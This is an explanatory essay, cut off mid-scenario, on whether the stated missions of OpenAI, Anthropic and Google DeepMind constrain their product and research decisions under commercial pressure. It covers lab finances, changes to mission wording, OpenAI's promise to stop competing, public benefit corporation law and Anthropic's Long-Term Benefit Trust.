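# How a stated mission can govern an AI lab's products and research, and where commercial pressure strains it

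## AI labs' missions and their need for money

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are three of the leading ones. Each states its purpose, or mission, in a charter, a tax filing, a certificate of incorporation or a public web page. The wording differs, but all three missions name humanity as the beneficiary. The labs also need enormous sums of money, and the people and companies who supply it mostly want a return. So a lab's leaders regularly have to decide what to build, when to release it and whom to sell it to in situations where the mission might conflict with the need for money.

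### The three labs

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It still says its mission is to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its charter loosely defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission's wording in nine years of tax filings. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

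Anthropic makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its mission as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and, unusually, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board.

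Google DeepMind combines two older labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and is led by Demis Hassabis. Its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but it has no special legal form that reflects this mission. It belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Lévesque (2026) classifies as a traditional for-profit corporation in *Public Good or Private Gain?*.

### Where the commercial pressure comes from

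Commercial pressure here means the influence of revenue, investors, competitors and the cost of computing power on a lab's decisions. Computing power, or compute, means the specialised chips and data centres a lab uses to train its models and run them for customers. Its cost drives much of the pressure from the other three sources, and a lab has to pay to develop a model before the model can earn revenue. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion, or about 80% of the combined total, on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models.

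OpenAI gives the same reason for turning to outside investors. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take "on the order of $10B", far more than it could raise in donations. It now expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 alone, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

Labs also have to commit this money years ahead. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter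 of 2026 was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. That is slightly less than the $70 billion due, which does not include salaries.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Kahn points out that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. By contrast, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) totals $630 billion of infrastructure deals with suppliers from the original filing and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them, by value. Anthropic therefore told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

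Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The lab can therefore buy compute more cheaply by committing to it for longer, but each new commitment raises the revenue it must find later, whatever its leaders come to think of a particular product or customer.

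Even so, Anthropic is not short of money today. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The pressure comes from the growth that the commitments assume.

Anthropic then raised more money by going public. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offering price of $83 that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Google, one of these investors, also supplies Anthropic and competes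 with it.

Those private shares normally carry no votes, and the founders and the trust hold most of the power over the board. But a lab that pays its staff partly in shares, and that may want to raise more money, has reasons to care about its share price whoever controls the board. Nolan reports that some people already doubt that Anthropic's safety-first culture will last once it is a public company. A spokesperson responded that the company remains true to its vision.

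#### Is Anthropic profitable?

How much Anthropic earns or loses depends on the measure, and press accounts from the same few weeks differ by tens of billions of dollars. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The adjusted version leaves out pay in shares and some other non-cash charges. The net result counts everything, and in 2026 it is dominated by one accounting item. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the recorded value of those notes, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the first-half "loss" of $80 billion mostly reflected the rising share price.

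| Measure for Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result | Second quarter | $974 million profit | Rijo |
| Operating result | Third quarter | $567 million loss, after $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations | Rijo |
| Adjusted operating margin | Third quarter | Profit of 15% of revenue, without share-based pay and the donation charges | Nolan |
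| Net result | Third quarter | $23.3 billion loss, mostly the accounting charge on the notes | Nolan |
| Operating result | January to September | $1.26 billion loss on revenue of $33.2 billion | Lévesque |
| Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) | First half | About $3.45 billion coming in | Tully |

The operating result and cash flow matter most for judging commercial pressure because they show whether sales cover expenses. On both measures, Anthropic was close to breaking even.

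#### OpenAI's tighter position

OpenAI was far from making a profit. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% on the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, which is about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) gives the operating loss as $13.5 billion. The difference is $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which the adjusted figure leaves out. That sum comes from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal's. OpenAI's revenue should also be compared with Anthropic's carefully, because Anthropic includes the sales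 it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's growth then stalled. At the end of November, its annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations. Forlini also describes OpenAI struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the target and the valuation. The company reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, close to three years of spending at this year's rate, and plans to list its own shares in 2027. Weak sales figures would be especially unwelcome in the year or so before the listing.

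GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, was partly blamed for the stall. Customers could switch to Google's Neon or Amazon's Ergo, which came out within about two weeks of each other, and Neon was soon taking market share. Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. In a market like this, a safety test that delays a release by a month costs a lab revenue, and its finance department can estimate how much.

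Google DeepMind does not have to persuade investors of its own, because its money comes from Alphabet, which has other large businesses. But it still competes for the same customers as other labs, and Alphabet's shareholders expect a return, as other companies' shareholders do.

### What it means for a mission to govern

Companies use their missions to describe themselves to outsiders, such as investors, regulators and possible recruits. These descriptions are easy to write and tend to change to suit the audience. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as normal as possible. He thought it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic undersold its mission to people buying shares, and a lab might just as easily oversell its mission to people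 it hopes to hire. A lab's description of its mission is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves, whether the description sounds ambitious or modest.

A mission can also help staff coordinate. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Put the mission first" as one of the company's values, on the grounds that a shared purpose lets people "act swiftly together" when competing goals might have divided them. But this benefit doesn't show that a company puts its mission ahead of profit, since an airline whose staff all believe in cheap flights has it too.

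Anthropic goes further in the same passage and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". This is a much stronger claim, because an arbiter is needed only when the parties disagree. The mission would have to lead Anthropic to a different decision than its commercial interest alone would. A mission that does this for a lab is a *binding mission*. A mission governs a lab when it binds often enough, and on large enough matters, to shape what the lab builds, researches, releases and refuses.

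Lévesque, a law professor, thinks that no leading lab has such a mission. She argues that the companies all start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to corporate incentives, and end up resolving "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Because she says "any", a single clear counterexample would refute her claim, though recognising one is hard.

The labs' own accounts don't help much in judging whether the mission governs their decisions. OpenAI says that its present structure ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". If the two always did, the mission would never change a commercial decision. There is a serious argument that the money serves the mission, since a lab that can't afford frontier models will have little say in how they turn out, and a lab that is both careful and successful may push its rivals to be careful too. But this argument justifies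 too much. Nearly every profitable decision helps pay for compute, so a lab can present nearly all of them as decisions for the mission.

One way round this is to ask what a purely commercial lab would have decided with the same models, cash, contracts, rivals and laws. This imaginary lab seeks only shareholder value, but it does so competently and over the long run. It protects its reputation, stays out of court, and keeps customers and researchers who would leave if it behaved recklessly. It would therefore do a good deal of safety work. Anthropic writes that building trustworthy and secure systems is a responsibility and that "the market agrees". That is probably true of many such systems, so building them doesn't distinguish a lab governed by its mission from a purely commercial one.

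A lab that departs from what a commercial lab would have done is not necessarily governed by its mission, since labs can also lose money through confusion, vanity or a founder's hobby. The departure has to fit the mission, and the mission has to be the reason for it. Even a mission that does govern a lab may not lead to good results, because the lab could make real sacrifices for a mistaken idea of what benefits humanity.

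A hypothetical lab is a week from launching a model when its testers find a flaw that would let attackers read files uploaded by corporate customers. Fixing it would take a month and cost $300 million in lost sales. The lab estimates that launching with the flaw would cost $1 billion in cancelled contracts. It delays the launch and says its mission required it to. Its leaders may sincerely mean this, but a purely commercial lab would also have delayed, to save $700 million. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from the delay about whether the lab is governed by its mission or by profit.

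Now suppose the flaw exposes people who are not customers and have no legal claim, and the lab expects to lose only $50 million through bad publicity. The commercial lab launches on time. A lab that still takes the month gives up a net $250 million. This is a *costly decision*, meaning one that gives up money, speed or market position the lab could have had. To outsiders, this delay would look much like the one in the previous case, and the lab could publish the same statement about both.

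## Writing a mission specific enough to rule something out

A lab that wants a binding mission first has to decide how specific to make the wording. "Benefit humanity" will still make sense after any change in technology, but it is hard to name a product that would clearly violate it. Outsiders can see whether a lab has kept a specific commitment, such as a promise to publish all its research, but that commitment can turn out to be a mistake.

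Anthropic has faced the same trade-off in shaping its models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith compare clear rules with good judgement. Rules make violations easier to spot and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution generally favours judgement and reserves rules mainly for cases where errors are very harmful, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions arguably apply to a company that builds a dangerous technology and owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, so the case for firm rules is stronger for the lab than for its model.

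OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, an early language model, shows a risk of writing specific bans into a mission. The company once worried about releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. If OpenAI had banned releasing such models in its founding documents, it would have committed itself to a mistake.

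### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

OpenAI's nonprofit briefly describes its mission or main activities in its yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects these descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

In its 2016 mission statement, OpenAI made several commitments critics could judge it by. It would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", choose the path for AI "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

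OpenAI dropped the sentence about open sharing in the filing for 2018 and the words "as a whole" in the filing for 2020. In the filing for 2021, it replaced "most likely to benefit" with "benefits" and changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. It added the word "safely" in the filing for 2022. In the filing for 2024, it cut the statement to a single aim, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", removing both "safely" and the reference to being free from a need for financial return.

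Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, lists six versions of the text, which makes five changes, not six. Gioino also wrongly reports that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, when it appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023. Every filing before 2024 did mention safe AI in some form, however, so the latest is the first with no reference to safety.

When OpenAI announced its plan to restructure, it said it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This explanation has some merit, because the new sentence closely matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not invent it to please recent investors. But the Charter adds commitments to that sentence, and the tax filing no longer includes any. Keeping the same goal also doesn't explain why OpenAI removed a limit on how it would pursue that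 goal.

The simplest explanation is that the limit no longer described the company. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, points to a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 that would have become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. The phrase had been under strain since 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment, so it could still argue that the nonprofit itself was unconstrained. It repeated the phrase in five more filings while Microsoft's investment grew to more than $13 billion.

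These statements have limited legal weight. Willison notes that the IRS can use them to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. They don't set rules about which products to build, though. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document under Delaware law, matters more. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for the restructuring, defines the mission by that certificate and does not mention the tax filings. Under the memorandum, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The filings are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to describe itself than of what it had to do.

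Ebrahim, a management professor who noticed that "safely" had disappeared from the mission, thinks the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI ranks profits above safety. He also thinks its boards will be hard to hold to account for a goal their mission does not mention. The first claim is too strong, because the restructuring terms require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. But his concern about accountability is still valid. The mission's wording does not rank safety above speed, so a director who believes that humanity gains from fast releases can consider only the mission and still vote to release quickly.

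### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI still publishes its Charter, which has four parts.

**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also says "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

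The Charter has less force over OpenAI's business decisions, such as whether to sell advertising, than it did before 2025. The operating agreement of the old for-profit subsidiary placed the company's duty to the mission and the Charter above "any obligation to generate a profit". That passage is quoted in Lawfare and in Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers. In the public benefit corporation that replaced the subsidiary, directors must put the mission first only on safety and security.

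**Long-term safety.** OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging others to adopt that research. This part also includes the promise to stop competing, discussed below.

Under the technical leadership principle in its charter, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This gives OpenAI a permanent reason to keep up with its rivals, no matter what that requires.

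**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 these included publishing most of its research, though it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce this publishing. OpenAI therefore had a mission-based reason to drop open sharing from its tax filing for 2018, although secrecy also suits a company with competitors.

### The promise to stop competing

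The Charter's most specific commitment covers the case where a rival is about to reach AGI first. If that rival is "value-aligned" and cares about safety, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and help it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's Charter counts the company's mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. A promise to help a competitor win follows from that mission, though few companies would make one. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

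To act on the promise, someone would have to judge that the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, is close to AGI, will probably get there before OpenAI, and has a better than even chance of succeeding within two years. The Charter doesn't name anyone to make these judgements or define "value-aligned". In practice OpenAI's own leaders would decide, and they could keep competing if they judged that any one of these conditions wasn't met.

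OpenAI's leaders would probably find a reason not to help a rival. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the labs race because they fear each other, with each chief executive believing himself "the safe pair of hands". A leader who believes this will not certify a rival as value-aligned. The Charter also doesn't say which rival OpenAI should help in a close race. If OpenAI and two rivals each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, both rivals would meet the typical trigger for assistance, but neither would be clearly ahead of OpenAI.

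It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older OpenAI post, cited the promise and the cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap, but the promise survived the restructuring, at least on paper. Delaware's conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and California's require it to publish the Charter.

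In April 2026, Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They omit the Charter's promise to step aside. The omission doesn't cancel that promise, since Altman did not say that the new principles replaced the Charter, but Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded from it that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did pledge that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so his silence on its most unusual commitment is hard to excuse. The closest the new text comes is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. It doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival.

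OpenAI's view of competition has changed too. In 2018 it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented commercial competition as a driver of progress that "helps prevent a concentration of power". Anyone who accepts this has a reason within the mission itself never to stop competing. But OpenAI also argues in the statement for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Limits that bind every lab would disadvantage OpenAI less than stepping aside alone.

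Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on the mission and describe how it is preparing to keep that promise. OpenAI could go further by naming a judge from outside its management and publishing that person's yearly assessment of each rival. Outsiders would then notice if a rival met the conditions and OpenAI kept competing.

### Does making money serve the mission?

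Anthropic has explained at some length why people who fear AI should build and sell it. The argument appears in Claude's constitution and in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Laid out in steps, with one premise that Anthropic mostly leaves unstated, it runs:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. If so, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.
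3. Anthropic is a safety-focused lab and will remain one. (This is the unstated premise.)
4. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of revenue.
5. Therefore, earning revenue serves Anthropic's mission.

The constitution calls the decision to build AI "a calculated bet". It describes commercial success as "central to our mission" because success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

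*Core views* defends the second premise in more detail. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers would need such systems to study them. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on AI feedback guided by written principles. Researchers also need to learn how these methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that convincing evidence of this will come only from work on large models. The essay concedes that this creates "a difficult trade-off", because safety-minded research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

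Each of the first three premises can be disputed. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, finds it unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from moving faster, so a claim that they will resist doing so needs a long defence. This objection applies to the third premise. Herbst's account of the labs' mutual distrust challenges the first two. If every lab thinks it is the careful one, the argument implies that all of them should race, and powerful AI comes "regardless" partly because they all accepted the argument.

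A bigger problem is that the conclusion can justify almost any profitable act. Suppose a product earns a lab $500 million a year and does $2 billion of harm to the public. The argument implies that the lab should still sell it if each dollar of revenue does more than $4 of good for the mission. A lab that thinks it is helping to prevent human extinction can easily believe that. Anthropic has given reasons to think its revenue does some good, but the argument includes no estimate of how much, and without one a lab can justify any harm by guessing a large enough benefit. Altman reasons in a similar way when he attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of compute to a belief in "universal prosperity". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes his principles as also serving to justify business decisions.

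Anthropic's defenders can reply that the argument was never meant to justify every product. A hospital needs income to treat patients, but that doesn't justify selling them useless operations. Revenue serves the mission only while it supports a lab that is still focused on safety, and Anthropic's own documents describe cases where it would not. Askell and Carlsmith write that help is undesirable when it creates serious risks to the world, even though customers might pay for it. *Core views* says that in a pessimistic scenario, where AI safety is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic would have to sound the alarm and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic also says that worry about speeding up AI has delayed at least one product. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only once the gap to the best public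 models had narrowed.

This reply shows that the argument has limits, but Anthropic decides when the argument has reached them. *Core views* warns that signs of the pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and it doesn't name a result that would count as such a sign.

A testable version would depend on the extra revenue from each product. The fourth premise supports earning enough to stay at the frontier, not earning every available dollar. So a lab could agree to cite the mission in favour of a harmful product only after showing that, without that product, it would fall behind the frontier or have to cut named safety work. Anthropic would struggle to show this for the $500 million product, because that sum is about 0.3% of the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September 2026.

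The lab would also need to write down in advance which revenue it will refuse, however large the amount. In 2023 Anthropic planned "externally legible commitments" to build more capable models only if it could meet safety standards, and its safety framework is one such commitment. But safety frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities, and most commercial temptations don't involve those.

### One product under eight texts

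Imagine an app that shows each user an endless stream of short AI-made videos. It learns what keeps that person watching, makes more of it and sells advertising in between. It is legal, it creates no risk of catastrophe, and it would earn billions of dollars. Early tests show that users enjoy it, sleep less and see their friends less often. (OpenAI had a real AI video app, Sora, whose closure it announced in March 2026, as Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* (2026) reported.)

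The mission in Anthropic's charter is the one sentence already quoted. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* adds five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. These goals give outsiders more to measure, but they describe desirable outcomes that depend on many people besides Anthropic, and they don't specify anything Anthropic will refuse to do.

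| Mission text | What it means for the video feed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 | Forbids it if the motive is money. The feed would also have to be the way of advancing AI "most likely" to benefit humanity. |
| OpenAI's filings for 2022 and 2023 | Forbid it if the motive is money, and require a case that it is safe. It no longer has to be the best option. |
| OpenAI's filing for 2024 | Permits it. The feed isn't AGI and could help pay for AGI. |
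| OpenAI's Charter | Permits it unless someone shows harm to humanity. A critic could add that OpenAI aims to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission". |
| OpenAI's 2026 principles | Probably permit it with restrictions at first. Altman wants to give users wide freedom, but also to avoid "corrosive societal effects" and to be cautious under uncertainty. |
| Anthropic's charter | Permits it, subject to an argument about "responsibly" and "long-term". |
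| Anthropic's 2026 report | Counts against it without forbidding it. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei hopes for technology that deepens "creativity and kinship instead of eroding them". |
| Google DeepMind's mission | Permits it, subject to an argument about "responsibly". |

Only OpenAI's older filings come close to ruling out the video feed, and they do it by restricting the motive, which is hard to prove. OpenAI could have said it was building the feed because people enjoy it, and no outsider could have shown otherwise. A mission that is specific about one danger may offer almost no guidance on another. Altman's principles are weaker than the Charter on racing to AGI, but they are more useful here because "corrosive societal effects" describes the likely harm of a video feed quite well.

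A lab could rule out a feed of AI-made videos with one sentence in its mission: "We will not design any product to maximise the time people spend on it." This would still allow a tool for making videos. An employee could check compliance by looking at what the ranking system optimises, without guessing at anyone's motives. But the rule would also forbid a language-learning app that tries to keep students practising for as long as possible, which many people would consider a good product. The lab could write an exception for education, but then someone would have to decide whether a feed of AI-made history videos qualifies.

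## Deciding who can enforce the mission

Someone has to settle cases like the history videos, and the ruling has little effect if the managers who want the product can ignore it. A lab's founders can give the final say to its directors, an outside body that chooses the directors, or a committee with a veto, or they can leave it with the ordinary owners. Anthropic and OpenAI have each combined several of these options. Both are PBCs, so both start from the duties Delaware law places on a PBC's directors.

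### What a PBC's directors owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end. In practice, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, managers can get away with sacrificing profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. The PBC form allows large, obvious and lasting sacrifices.

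The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets no weights for the three things a PBC's directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated public benefit. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give each a third of the weight, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. Directors could also give profit 90%.

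The PBC form permits a binding mission but doesn't require one. The lab in the first section could protect people who aren't its customers by delaying a launch for a month, at a net cost of $250 million. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to defend the delay unless they could argue that it would eventually pay off. PBC directors could lawfully delay or launch, and the law protects them either way if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not do something "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

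Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, applied this test in July 2026. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case as a landmark. MPower Financing, a student lender and a PBC, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted financing from two existing lenders, which let the lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. When control of an ordinary company changes hands, its directors must seek the highest value reasonably available. The court dismissed the claims, holding that PBC directors have no such duty because pursuing price alone would contradict their duty to balance.

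This matters to any lab that might receive a takeover offer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. But the MPower stockholders never challenged how the directors had weighed the public benefit, so the court had no reason to examine it. A board could invoke the same protection whether it sold a lab to a reckless buyer or turned the buyer away.

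A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company's success against them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Members of the public can't, even when the mission names all of humanity, because the mission doesn't give directors a legal duty to them.

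The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a listed company worth $1 trillion:

- 2% of the shares would be worth 0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion.
- Shares worth $2 million would be $2 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002% of the company.

The $2 million threshold applies to Anthropic, and it is one ten-thousandth of what the 2% rule would require. At the offering price of $83, a plaintiff would need about 24,100 shares. A charity or a handful of well-paid employees could afford that. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its stockholders still need 2%, which only very large investors could reach alone. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned, its threshold will also drop to $2 million.

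A low threshold doesn't make these suits easy to win. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or acted beyond the range of sound judgement. Even then, OpenAI's certificate shields directors who have no personal conflict from paying damages, which leaves little financial reason to sue. Activists can sue the board for neglecting humanity, but a hedge fund can also use the same right to sue it for neglecting the share price.

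The law gives directors a great deal of freedom, and how they use it depends heavily on who can appoint or remove them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic calls its arrangement "novel". It has five classes of shares, and only the first two in the table carry financial rights.

| Class | Holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
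| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust can appoint four of the seven board members. The founders' share normally determines who fills the other three seats and the outcome of almost every other stockholder vote. Public investors therefore have no reliable way to change the board, however many shares they buy.

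Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit the trustees' main task, which is to pick directors. But if they had to judge whether a model was dangerous, they would depend on other people's technical opinions, and the best-informed people would usually work for Anthropic.

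Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company, and each serves a one-year term. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The founders, unlike the trustees, have a financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would leave about $4 billion. Giving shares away doesn't weaken their control, because the single founders' share keeps its 50.1% of the vote no matter how little stock they hold, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more shares. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The founders'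 share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

This gives the mission some protection from impatient investors, because founders who believe in it can turn down revenue for years without fear of a stockholder revolt. But if the founders' own judgement drifts, the trust is the main check on them inside the company, so it matters who can change the trust.

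Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch", while Anthropic called it a failsafe. Anthropic did not disclose how large the supermajority had to be, though the lawyers who advised on the trust wrote that the threshold would grow over time. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors was public.

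The October prospectus describes a structure that is hard to change, and Stokel-Walker reports that changes need substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz reads the structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the people best placed to remove the trust's check are the managers it is meant to restrain and the staff who work for them. The founders would need the employees' support, though, and might not get it. Many employees own stock that would gain from a profitable release, but many also joined because of the mission.

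### A release the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that would bring in $2 billion a month. The safety tests are inconclusive. The trustees believe the model could help someone make a biological weapon and want it held back.

1. **The managers decide to release.** The trustees can object, but they can't veto the decision. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. Frazier could recall no explicit rule that would send such a decision to the board.
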